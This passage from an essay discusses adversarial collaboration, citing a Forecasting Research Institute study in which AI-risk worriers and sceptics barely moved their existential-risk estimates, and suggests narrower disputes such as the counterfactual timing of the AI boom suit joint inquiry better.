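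Opponents can also investigate a question together, which Daniel Kahneman called adversarial collaboration. This may not bring their views much closer. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people worried about AI and people sceptical of the risk to discuss their differences for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

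Joint work is more promising on narrower questions. Habryka and Christiano's dispute about $10 billion shrank once they compared what each counted as investment in AI. Two such opponents could go further if they disagreed about how much later the AI boom would have started without ChatGPT. Before either saw Google's internal launch plans from autumn 2022, they could agree on what the plans would have to contain for each to change his estimate.
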